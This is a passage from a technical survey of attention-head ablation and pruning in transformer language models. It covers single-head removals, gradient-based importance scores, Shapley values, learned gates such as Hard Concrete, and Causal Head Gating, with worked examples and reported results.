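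They compared two ways of choosing five heads to remove from Llama-3.1-8B. The quick method removed each head on its own, measured the effect, and took the top five. The slower method measured all the remaining heads again after each removal. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, removing the quickly chosen five lowered the score by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 55.4 for the other five. On a test of whether the model can swear, the drops were 59.9 and 87.5 points. Choosing heads from single removals therefore achieves most of the effect of the slower search, but on some tasks it falls well short.

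### Heads whose removal helps

Anyone who tests the removal of a hundred different heads and reports only the best result will probably find a gain, even if the true effects are all zero. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* removed single heads from four Qwen and Llama models and scored them on 500 maths problems. Accuracy often held steady and in many cases rose. In one model, removing a single head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. But that category contains only a few dozen of the problems, and the reported gains are for the best head in each subject, chosen using the same problems on which the gains were measured.

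Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, chose the heads on one set of examples and scored the model on another. They removed each head of three 3-billion-parameter models on its own, kept the ten best removals, and then tried every combination of up to three of those. On the held-out examples, accuracy rose for all three models on all four tasks, by between 1.3 and 13.1 points. The largest gain took SmolLM3 from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. Twelve gains out of twelve are hard to attribute to luck, but the smaller ones are less certain individually. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on a coding test, for example, is 8 problems out of 500. Nguyen and colleagues also say they don't know how stable the chosen heads are, since another sample of examples might have led to different ones.

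Nguyen and colleagues show how training can leave a harmful head in place, using a small attention model that learns two tasks at once. An input $U$ is irrelevant to task A, while task B requires $U$ multiplied by a number $a$. The model can't distinguish the tasks, so it has to use one coefficient for both, and training settles on the compromise $a/2$. With $a = 2$, the learned coefficient is 1. The correct coefficient is 0 for task A and 2 for task B, so the squared error is 1 on each task.

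The model has three heads, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates each input in one of them. The two other inputs each land in a different head from $U$ with probability 2/3, so $U$ has a head to itself with probability 4/9. Removing that head reduces the coefficient to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. Someone who tests only task A will conclude that the head was harmful, although removing it raises the combined error from 2 to 4. The proof covers a much simplified model, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that it explains the gains in real models.

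Another possible reason is that heads compete within a single task. For instance, removing one of the IOI circuit's negative name movers can raise the score if nothing else changes. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests something similar for code completion, where switching off a few selected heads raised accuracy but switching off too many made it collapse. The proposed explanation is that the removal settles a competition between circuits, but this remains a conjecture because the experiment did not identify the competing circuits.

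The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations accounts for the four gains among the 2019 encoder heads. The gains are at most 0.24 BLEU, so they could also be due to chance.

### Single removals in current language models

Much of the 2019 pattern holds in language models from 2024 and 2025: removing one head usually does little harm and sometimes helps. The exceptions, however, are far larger. In 2019, the most harmful removal of a single encoder head lowered the BLEU score by half a point. Bair and colleagues found that removing one of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, head 29 in layer 1 (counting from zero), lowered accuracy by 81.3 points in maths, 63.4 in coding and 37.9 on general language tests. On one coding benchmark, the model then answered every question with the same function, which tests whether a number is prime.

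Closing the gate of head 31 in the same layer lowered maths accuracy by 81.2 points. The two drops would add up to 162.5 points, but accuracy can't fall by more than 100, so this is another case where the effects of single removals can't be summed.

Bair and colleagues call these universal heads because several abilities fail without them. They found some in all three Llama models they tested and in two of the three Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. One is head 3 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-7B, whose removal lowered the maths score by 40.5 points. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* had already identified the same head, and removing it there brought accuracy on the 500 problems close to zero. Two groups thus found the same critical head with different tests, but both set its output to zero. Later layers never normally receive that input and may process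 it poorly, so some of the collapse could come from using zero as the replacement.

Other heads matter a lot for one ability and very little for the rest. When Bair and colleagues removed the five heads most important for maths from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.6 points, while the average on general language tests fell by 1.0. Two of the five, in layers 15 and 16, accounted for most of the damage. Earlier work found that one of these attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A researcher who tested only on general text could easily have concluded that both were redundant.

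The 2019 experiments could not have revealed such heads, because they tested each model on a single task. Neither of the newer studies tried removing single heads from a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

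## Ranking heads by the gradient of the gate and removing many at once

The surest way to find how many heads a model can lose together is to try every combination of open and closed gates. But BERT-base has 144 heads, and trying all $2^{144}$ combinations at a billion per second would take about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years.

A greedy search, which repeatedly removes the head whose removal does the least damage and then tests the rest again, takes much less computation than trying every combination. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on a layer of 16 neurons in a small image network, few enough to try every combination. As long as only a few neurons were removed, the best combination was not significantly better than the greedy choice. But a full greedy search of BERT-base still takes 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 evaluations,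 so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads with a score that can be computed without removing any.

### The slope of the loss at an open gate

The gates in these experiments are either 0 or 1, but the formula for a gated layer works for any value in between. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ therefore has a slope with respect to each gate, and the slope at 1 gives the rate at which the loss changes as the gate starts to close. Extending this straight line all the way to 0 gives an estimate of the cost of removing the head:

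$$\mathcal{L}(g_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(g_h = 1) \approx -\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_h}\right|_{g_h = 1}$$

Head $h$ contributes $g_h W_O^h r_i^h$ to the layer's output $a_i$ at position $i$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_h} = \sum_i \left(W_O^h\, r_i^h\right) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_i}.$$

The first factor is the head's contribution to the layer's output. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which backpropagation computes anyway. One forward and one backward pass over the data give the slopes of all the gates, whereas removing heads one at a time takes a separate forward pass for each head.

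In the two-head layer used earlier, head 1 writes (2, 1) and head 2 writes (−1, 1). Suppose the gradient of the loss is (−0.3, 0.1). Head 1's slope is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.5. Head 2's slope is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so removing it should lower the loss by about 0.4.

Michel and colleagues take the absolute value of the slope on each example $x$ and average over the data:

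$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial g_h}\right|$$

### Why the score uses absolute values

Without the absolute value, a head with a slope of 0.5 on half the examples and −0.5 on the other half would score 0. Michel and colleagues found it crucial to prevent this cancellation.

In a fully trained model, the cancellation affects every head. Scaling a head's gate has the same effect as scaling its block of $W_O$, so the gate's slope equals the sum of each weight in the block times that weight's gradient. Molchanov and colleagues use the same identity for gates in image networks. Once training has converged, the average gradient of each weight is close to zero (leaving aside penalties on large weights), and so is the average slope of each gate on the training data. Heads can then be distinguished only by how much their slopes vary between examples. *Pruning Convolutional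 Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) shows that if the slopes follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value measures this variation, because it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$.

The absolute value also discards the gradient's sign. Held and Yang (2022) object in *Shapley Head Pruning* that the score therefore can't separate harmful heads from useful ones, since the loss is sensitive to both.

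### Normalising within each layer

Michel and colleagues then divide each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. They took this step from the 2016 paper, whose raw scores varied in scale with depth. If one layer's two heads score 3 and 4, and another's score 0.03 and 0.04, both pairs become 0.6 and 0.8. The ranking can no longer show that one layer as a whole matters more than another.

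In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues reported that this normalisation fails in networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer much as the residual stream does. The rank correlation between the 2016 method's scores and the measured effects of removing each unit was 0.97 in VGG11, an image network without skip connections, and 0.29 in ResNet-101, which has them. This is a reason to check a ranking of attention heads with and without the normalisation, although the comparison doesn't show how much the normalisation distorts such a ranking.

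### Relevance coefficients in 1989

Differentiating with respect to a gate that stays at 1 long predates the transformer. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) multiplied the activity of each unit in a small network by a coefficient. They defined a unit's relevance as the error with the coefficient at 0 minus the error with it at 1, and approximated this by the negative of the error's slope with respect to the coefficient at 1. They did not trust large weights as a sign of importance, because the effects of several large weights can cancel, or the units that receive them may already be saturated.

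Their procedure was to train the network, remove the least relevant unit, retrain and repeat. In one test, the network had to sort drawings of trains into two groups using seven features, though two well-chosen ones were enough. The procedure found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random removal would have succeeded 9.5% of the time.

Mozer and Smolensky also encountered vanishing slopes. In a network with two hidden units, one unit handled a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases and the other handled the single exception. With the usual squared error, the relevance estimates were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. This happened because the slope of a squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target, and the network had learned the 15 ordinary cases best. When they switched to the absolute error, the estimates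 became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

Optimal Brain Damage, published by LeCun and colleagues in 1990, treats the slope as zero and uses the curvature of the loss instead. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues went back to the slope, but took its absolute value, and applied it to the feature maps of image networks. They describe their score as a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss by a straight line. In their implementation, scoring by curvature took 30 times as long. Michel and colleagues note that their head score is equivalent to this Taylor score.

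### When the slope gives the wrong answer

A straight line is a good approximation only if the loss stays close to it all the way from 1 to 0. Three simple loss functions show what can happen:

| Loss as a function of the gate $g$ | Slope at $g = 1$ | Estimated cost of removal | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3(1-g)$ | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| $4(1-g)^2$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $4g(1-g)$ | −4 | 4 | 0 |

In the first row, the estimate is exact. In the second, the slope suggests that the head is useless, but removing it raises the loss more than removing either of the others. In the third, the slope suggests that removing the head would raise the loss by 4, but the loss is zero whether the gate is 0 or 1.

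The second row resembles a fully trained model, where the average slope is close to zero for every head. Taking the absolute value of each example's slope before averaging only partly helps. Suppose the loss is $4(1.1-g)^2$ on half the examples and $4(0.9-g)^2$ on the rest. The slopes at 1 are −0.8 and 0.8, so the head scores 0.8, while removing it raises the loss by 4 on average. Replacing 1.1 and 0.9 with 1.01 and 0.99 lowers the score to 0.08, but removing the head still raises the loss by 4 on average. The score depends on how much the best gate value varies across examples, which need not reflect how much removing the head raises the loss. A slope also misses backup heads, because it is measured with every other head still on.

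Including the curvature corrects the second row exactly, because half the second derivative is 4. In practice, the slope alone often does well. When Molchanov and colleagues compared both estimates with measured removals in the image network ResNet-18, the rank correlation was 0.92 for the slope and 0.96 with curvature included. But when they moved the gate from after a normalisation step to before it, the slope's correlation fell to 0.30. That step rescales each channel separately, so it probably undoes a slight change in the gate but can't undo a complete removal. A head's gate also comes before a normalisation, but this one is milder because it rescales the whole residual stream rather than the head's output alone.

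For attention heads, the slope does carry some information. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) applies the score to a BART-large model that summarises dialogues. Masking the highest-ranked heads in every layer lowered ROUGE-L by 3.4%, compared with 0.5% for the lowest-ranked heads. The heads' scores also changed somewhat with the random seed and learning rate used in fine-tuning, so part of any ranking is specific to one training run.

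### How many heads can go together

After ranking the heads, Michel and colleagues closed the gates of the lowest-scoring ones across the whole model, 10% at a time, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40%, roughly 58 heads in each case, without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply beyond that. BERT could lose more heads on other tasks, up to 60% when judging whether a film review is positive, and 50% when judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same.

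Although nearly every encoder head had seemed dispensable when removed alone, only about a fifth of the translation model's heads could be spared when many were removed together in this order.

Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in the order of their single-removal effects. The gradient order was faster to compute and gave better results, even though the slope only estimates the effect that a single removal measures, and they had measured those removals on the same data they used to score the pruned models. Noise is a likely explanation. Few of the encoder removals had changed BLEU significantly, so much of the single-removal order was probably chance, whereas the slope uses small changes in the loss for every example. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) compares both orders with one that ranks heads by how much their attention weights contribute to the model's decision, and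 finds this ranking competitive with the gradient order.

Removing many heads at once without much loss shows that the model can do without that set, but a failed removal doesn't show that every set of the same size is needed, because a better order might have picked other heads. In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) found such sets by optimising the scores without changing the trained weights. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, accuracy on MultiNLI stayed above 70%, compared with less than 50% using the gradient order. In a small translation model with 24 of 72 heads left, their method scored more than 20 BLEU, while the gradient order scored close to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the 2019 method considerably underestimates how many heads can be removed. The 20% and 40% are therefore minimum figures for the share of heads that those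 models can lose on those tasks.

### Encoder-decoder attention

The figure of 20% for the translation model covers three kinds of attention, which differ greatly in how many heads can be removed. Michel and colleagues pruned each kind while leaving the other two intact. With only 20% of the heads left in either encoder or decoder self-attention, the model still reached around 30 BLEU, compared with 36 when intact. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations. In the earlier test, too, reducing the last encoder-decoder layer to one head did by far the most damage.

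Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a different translation model. When they trained the model and selected its heads at the same time, far more encoder-decoder heads survived than heads of the other two kinds. When fewer than 16 heads remained in total, none were encoder self-attention heads. The model could adapt its weights as it lost heads, so the result doesn't apply to a model that has already been trained.

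### Pruning at different stages of training

Michel and colleagues repeated the joint pruning on a smaller German-to-English model after successive epochs (passes through the training data). After the first and second epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, whatever their scores, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the BLEU score. The experiment followed only one model, and keeping 85–90% of the score is a looser standard than "no noticeable harm", but the results suggest that the division into important and unimportant heads develops during training.

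*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how this could happen. In the model, the input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal made from $F$ hidden directions, or features. A single attention layer with $H$ heads must find and output that vector. Early in training, all the heads align with the average signal. Later they diverge and learn the remaining features one after another, strongest first.

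After training, Sagitova and colleagues removed heads greedily and scaled up the output of the rest to compensate. With $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features, they could remove about $H - F$ heads before the error grew much, so roughly one head per feature had to stay. With 8 heads and 4 features, for example, about 4 could go. The remaining heads don't each handle one feature, because with the standard softmax each head learns a combination of features. The estimate of how many heads can be removed is an observation from simulations, not a theorem.

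If real transformers behave similarly, the share of removable heads depends on how many heads the model has relative to what the task requires, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage in two models. The theory can't yet predict that percentage for a language model because it covers one layer with no output projection or residual stream, and it includes no method for counting the features in a task such as translation.

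### Averaging over many random masks

Single removals and slopes both describe a head's effect when all the other gates are open. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average its effect over many settings of the other gates. Imagine starting with every gate closed and opening them one by one in random order. A head's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment its gate opens:

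$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \left[V(S_\pi \cup \{h\}) - V(S_\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all orders of the $N$ heads, $S_\pi$ is the set of heads opened before $h$, and $V$ is the model's score when only a given set of heads is open. When either of two heads is enough for a task worth one point, each gets a value of ½, because only the first to open raises the score, and each is first in half of the orders. Unlike the drops from single removals, the values always add up to the difference in score between the intact model and one with every gate closed.

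Held and Yang computed these values for the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model fine-tuned in English on the same kind of inference task as MultiNLI. An exact calculation needs all $2^{144}$ masks, so they sampled random orders and took two shortcuts from *Neuron Shapley* (2020). They abandoned an order once fewer than half the heads remained open, and they stopped sampling a head once they were confident that its value was positive. The first shortcut changes the score, which now measures a head's effect only in models that keep at least half their heads. This is arguably an advantage, since a head's contribution to a model with almost no other heads is weak evidence of its contribution to the intact model.

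A Shapley value can be negative, unlike the gradient score. Held and Yang removed only the heads with clearly negative values, between four and nine depending on the language. Accuracy on separate test data rose in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average. Removing the same number of heads by gradient score raised it by about 0.4 points. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages.

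Removing heads in order of their Shapley values beat removing them in order of the gradient by only 0.6 points on average across all levels of pruning, although the gap reached 12.2 points with about 44% of the heads left. Without the two shortcuts, the sampled Shapley values did about one point worse than the gradient on average, presumably because the estimates were too noisy.

Held and Yang estimate that the method takes $3.27 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, about 100 times as many as the gradient score. The calculation took several days on one graphics card, with only 512 examples per language. The amount of computation is still an obstacle in 2026. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to words and image patches instead of heads, notes that an accurate estimate can take thousands of forward passes for a single example. *Shapley Neuron Values for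 Continual Learning* (2026) still relies on the adaptive sampling from 2020.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reduces the computation by considering only single heads and pairs. However, it replaces the task score with the entropy of the positions the heads attend to, which measures how varied those positions are. Like an attention map, this entropy can't show whether the model needs a head.

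## Learning which gates to close

The gradient score measures each head while all the others are on, so it can't account for how heads combine. Several methods instead adjust all the gates together, using the same gradient descent that trains a network's weights, until they find a combination that works. But gradient descent makes small changes, and a gate that must be 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount.

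Allowing values between 0 and 1 makes the gates trainable but doesn't determine which ones to close, since a head with its gate at 0.3 is neither on nor off. A penalty on the size of the gates would push all of them down, including those of heads the model needs. A better penalty, called an $L_0$ penalty, would add a fixed amount to the loss for every gate that isn't exactly zero. But that amount is the same for a gate at 0.01 as for a gate at 1, so the penalty has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

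### The Hard Concrete gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, got around this by making each gate random and training its probabilities. They designed their Hard Concrete gate to remove weights and neurons from image networks during training, but it works the same way for attention heads. Each gate has one trainable number, $\log\alpha$, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. Every training step draws a new value for the gate in three stages:

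1. **Sample.** Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and compute $s = \sigma\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ is 2/3, and lower values push $s$ towards the two ends.
2. **Stretch.** Compute $\bar{s} = 1.2s - 0.1$, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
3. **Clip.** Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The result is the gate, $z$.

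With $\log\alpha = 0$, four possible draws give these gates:

| $u$ | Sampled $s$ | Stretched $\bar{s}$ | Gate $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The stretch lets the gate reach exactly 0 or 1, values that $s$ can only approach. At this setting, about 17% of draws close the gate completely and another 17% open it completely. All the randomness comes from $u$, so for any given $u$ the gate is an ordinary function of $\log\alpha$, and training can use its slope. The slope is zero for draws clipped to 0 or 1, but the other draws provide enough slope for training to proceed.

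The penalty uses the probability that the gate isn't zero, which has an exact formula:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

This probability is 0.99 when $\log\alpha$ is 3, 0.83 when it is 0 and 0.20 when it is −3. It changes smoothly, so gradient descent can lower it. Training minimises the task loss plus a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities, so a gate tends to close unless its head lowers the task loss by more than the penalty. After training, the experimenter drops the noise and sets the gate to $1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha) - 0.1$, clipped as before. The gate is then exactly 0 if $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 if it is above about 2.4.

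### Gumbel-sigmoid gates and contextual entrainment

Another method keeps every gate at exactly 0 or 1 throughout training and uses an approximate gradient. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses this method to find the heads responsible for contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat what is in its prompt. For example, if "Paris is part of France" comes before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", the model becomes more likely to repeat that sentence as its answer.

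Each head has a trainable number $\ell$, and every training step adds random noise $g$ to it. The gate is

$$m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma\big((\ell + g)/\tau\big) > \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The noise has the same distribution as $\log u - \log(1-u)$ in the Hard Concrete gate, so the gate is open with probability $\sigma(\ell)$. After training, the gate is open if $\ell$ is positive.

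The jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of the sigmoid instead. This is called the straight-through estimator. Suppose $\ell + g$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 1. The sigmoid gives 0.62, so the gate is 1 and the head runs at full strength, but the backward pass uses the sigmoid's slope, 0.24. Louizos and colleagues decided against this method because its gradients are biased. Its advantage is that every gate is exactly 0 or 1 whenever the model runs.

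Liu and Chu's loss has three terms. The first rewards the model for favouring the answer it would have given without the extra sentence. The second keeps its output close to normal on questions that have no such sentence. The third penalizes each closed gate, whereas the Hard Concrete penalty applies to open ones. Pruning is used to find a small set of heads that can do a task, while Liu and Chu look for a small set whose removal stops a behaviour.

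Researchers trained a separate mask for each of 16 kinds of fact in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then selected the heads that at least half of a model's masks closed, which made up 2% to 4% of its heads. In the intact models, putting a sentence in the prompt raised that sentence's log-probability by an average of 2.02 per token, which makes each token about 7.5 times as probable. Closing the selected heads reduced the increase to 1.11, while closing the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

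The separate masks almost eliminated the effect, leaving an increase of 0.05, but they lowered accuracy on questions without context by 6.8 percentage points. Closing the shared heads lowered it by 2.3 points, and closing random heads lowered it by 4.1. The smaller drop from the shared heads is unsurprising, since the loss trains the masks to leave ordinary output unchanged. The random sets have as many heads as the shared set, so they may not be a fair comparison for the separate masks.

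### Fixing the number of heads

With a penalty, the experimenter chooses $\lambda$ and finds out afterwards how many heads are left. Li and colleagues found this number hard to control when they applied Hard Concrete gates to BERT's 144 heads. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of remaining heads from 30 to 11. Some increases in $\lambda$ left more heads, and no setting kept more than 117.

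Li and colleagues' own method keeps a preset number of heads, $K$. It adds noise to each head's trainable score and picks the $K$ highest. To make this selection trainable, it replaces each pick with a softmax over all the heads, lowers the scores of heads already picked, and adds up the $K$ results to get the gates. The softmax temperature falls during training, so the gates end up close to 0 or 1. Without this decrease, the selection never settled on one set of heads. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler version that picks exactly $K$ heads and uses the straight-through estimator. It did about as well until fewer than a sixth of the heads were left.

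### Ten heads out of 48

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used Hard Concrete gates to find out how many heads a translation model's encoder needs. They first sorted the heads by what each one attends to. Positional heads give their highest weight to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads pick out a grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object, more accurately than a guess based on distance alone. One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

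They then added gates to the 48 encoder heads of a trained English-to-Russian model and continued training with the penalty. With 10 heads left, the model scored within 0.15 BLEU of the original. A second model, trained on film and television subtitles, lost only 0.25 BLEU with four heads left. The gates on the positional and syntactic heads were the last to close.

During this pruning, the encoder's weights changed along with the gates. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the functions of the removed heads, but the rest of the encoder still could. As the number of heads fell, some positional heads did begin to follow grammatical relations too. The encoder can therefore learn to work with 10 heads, but this doesn't show that the original encoder was using only 10. The order of removal is also ambiguous, because a head may survive longest only because its function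 is hard for the other heads to learn.

Another of their experiments suggests how much a model can learn with few heads. They pruned heads from all three kinds of attention, then trained new models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. With 75 of 144 heads, the pruned model scored 29.62 BLEU and the new one 29.47, compared with 29.6 for the full model. With 26 heads, the scores were 28.90 and 28.41. Starting from a trained model raised the score by less than half a point in both cases.

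Li and colleagues compared frozen and changing weights. When BERT's weights could change along with the gates, its accuracy on MultiNLI with 12 heads was about 80%, a loss of 5.5 percentage points. Gates fitted to frozen weights did worse at almost every number of heads. Some of the gap may be due to shorter training, since the frozen version had one pass through the data to learn its gates and the other had three. The rest is presumably due to the weights adapting to the missing heads.

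### Causal Head Gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit soft gates to a language model with frozen weights. The method trains one number per head, 1,024 in the case of Llama-3.1-8B, which takes only minutes. It needs no matched pairs of prompts, only a dataset of prompts $x$ with target texts $y$, which can be as long as a worked solution to a maths problem. The loss is

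$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where $G_h$ is the gate of head $h$ and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped at both ends.

The sum of log-probabilities raises the gates of heads that help predict the target and lowers the gates of heads that make the prediction worse. A head that makes no difference receives no consistent push in either direction, so its gate may end up near 1 by accident, like the gate of a head the task needs. The term with $\lambda$ distinguishes the two by adding a small push, upwards if $\lambda$ is positive and downwards if it is negative. This push is weak enough that it should move only the gates that hardly affect the prediction.

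Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that common starting point they fit them twice more, once with an upward push, which gives the values $G^+$, and once with a downward push, which gives $G^-$. They then sort the heads into three classes:

| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
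| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | No change |

A head whose gate goes to 1 under the upward push and 0 under the downward push has an irrelevance score of $1 \times (1 - 0) = 1$. The paper's running text swaps the two terms, which would give such a head a score of 0.

A head's class depends on the other heads. If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing one head at a time misses both. When training pushes the gates toward 0, one of the two gates closes but the other stays open, because closing both would ruin performance on the task. The method then labels the head with the open gate facilitating and the other irrelevant. This is better than missing both, but the two heads are interchangeable, so which one gets which label is a matter of chance.

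### How stable the classes are

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using datasets of maths, syntax and commonsense questions. They repeated every fit with ten random seeds and assigned a head to a class if its score was at least 0.5. For syntax and commonsense, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating and more than 60% were irrelevant. For maths, 52.6% were facilitating and 39.0% were irrelevant. These shares were similar in all four models.

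A head's class depended heavily on the seed. Across the three tasks, 84.0% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few did so in all ten runs. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten runs | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
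| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Maths | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

If each syntax run had labelled a random quarter of the heads as facilitating, about 95% of heads would have received that label at least once and almost none in every run. The actual figures were roughly 70% and 1%, which are closer to random selection than to full agreement between runs. In every model, the percentage of heads labelled facilitating in at least one syntax run and the percentage labelled interfering in at least one add up to more than 100, so at least 19% of heads received both labels, usually in different runs. The maths results vary much less between runs.

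Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Noise could also explain part of the variation, since the gate of a head that hardly matters may end up on either side of 0.5. Repeating the fit with different seeds doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Testing the scores

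To check the classes, Nam and colleagues started from the $G^+$ gates and closed heads in order of their scores. Closing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the target text, closing irrelevant heads barely changed it, and closing interfering heads raised it until none were left. The scores therefore predict the effect of closing a head when the fitted gates are in place, but that effect may differ in the intact model, where every gate is 1.

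They also compared their facilitation scores with causal mediation analysis, which restores one head's normal output in a broken run (for instance, one with shuffled answers in the prompt's examples) and measures how far the right answer recovers. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the heads this method singled out had significantly higher facilitation scores than the others. This held for simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and for abstract patterns such as ABA.

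For this comparison, each head's score was its highest from 10 or 20 fits, so the comparison tested whether the head belongs to any set of heads that can do the task. The agreement doesn't show how many of the other high-scoring heads are false positives. Nam and colleagues expect some because they consider their method more sensitive than precise.

### Keeping one ability and removing another

A facilitation score doesn't show which part of a task a head contributes to. Given ten pairs of antonyms and a new word, for example, a model has to work out the task and then find the antonym. To separate such steps, Nam and colleagues fit a single set of gates to two datasets by minimising the loss on one minus the loss on the other, which produces gates that preserve one ability and destroy the other.

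They applied this contrastive version to two kinds of prompt, one with ten examples and the other with a written instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy collapsed on the kind of prompt the gates were meant to disable. On the other kind, it held up for three of the six tasks when the gates were meant to preserve instruction following, and for four when they were meant to preserve learning from examples.

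The results for turning singular nouns into plurals were mixed. With gates meant to preserve learning from examples, accuracy with examples fell only slightly, from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. Gates meant to preserve instruction following did far worse, lowering accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

The collapse by itself is weak evidence, because the gates were trained to cause it and there are many ways to break a model. One ability survived on a task the gates weren't fitted to, which is better evidence that the two abilities rely partly on different heads. However, it didn't survive in 5 of the 12 tests.

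Other researchers have since adopted Causal Head Gating. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) adds gates for MLP blocks to study why models make up answers instead of declining, and averages the scores over several seeds. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the three classes to confident errors and treats a gate that stays open despite pressure to close as a sign that its head is necessary. This inference is too strong, since the head may be one of an interchangeable pair.

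### Switching between two recorded outputs

A mask can also switch each component between its outputs in two different runs instead of turning it on and off. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, replace a component's output with

$$w\,v + (1-w)\,v'$$

where $v$ is its output on the current prompt and $v'$ its output on another prompt. With $w = 1$ nothing changes, and with $w = 0$ the other prompt's output takes over completely. Training adjusts $w$ between these limits, with a penalty that keeps the number of swapped components small, and the experimenter rounds it to 0 or 1 at the end.

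Davies and colleagues wanted to find the components of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable $x$ when the model works out a sum such as $x + y$. They trained the mask to choose components whose outputs would be swapped for those from another prompt, with two requirements. If the other prompt gives $x$ a different value, the swap should make the model produce the other prompt's answer. If the other prompt uses a different operation, such as subtraction, the swap should leave the answer unchanged.

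The mask selected nine of 1,600 heads and one of 40 MLP blocks. On new examples, it met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. It also worked for multiplication, which wasn't in the training data.

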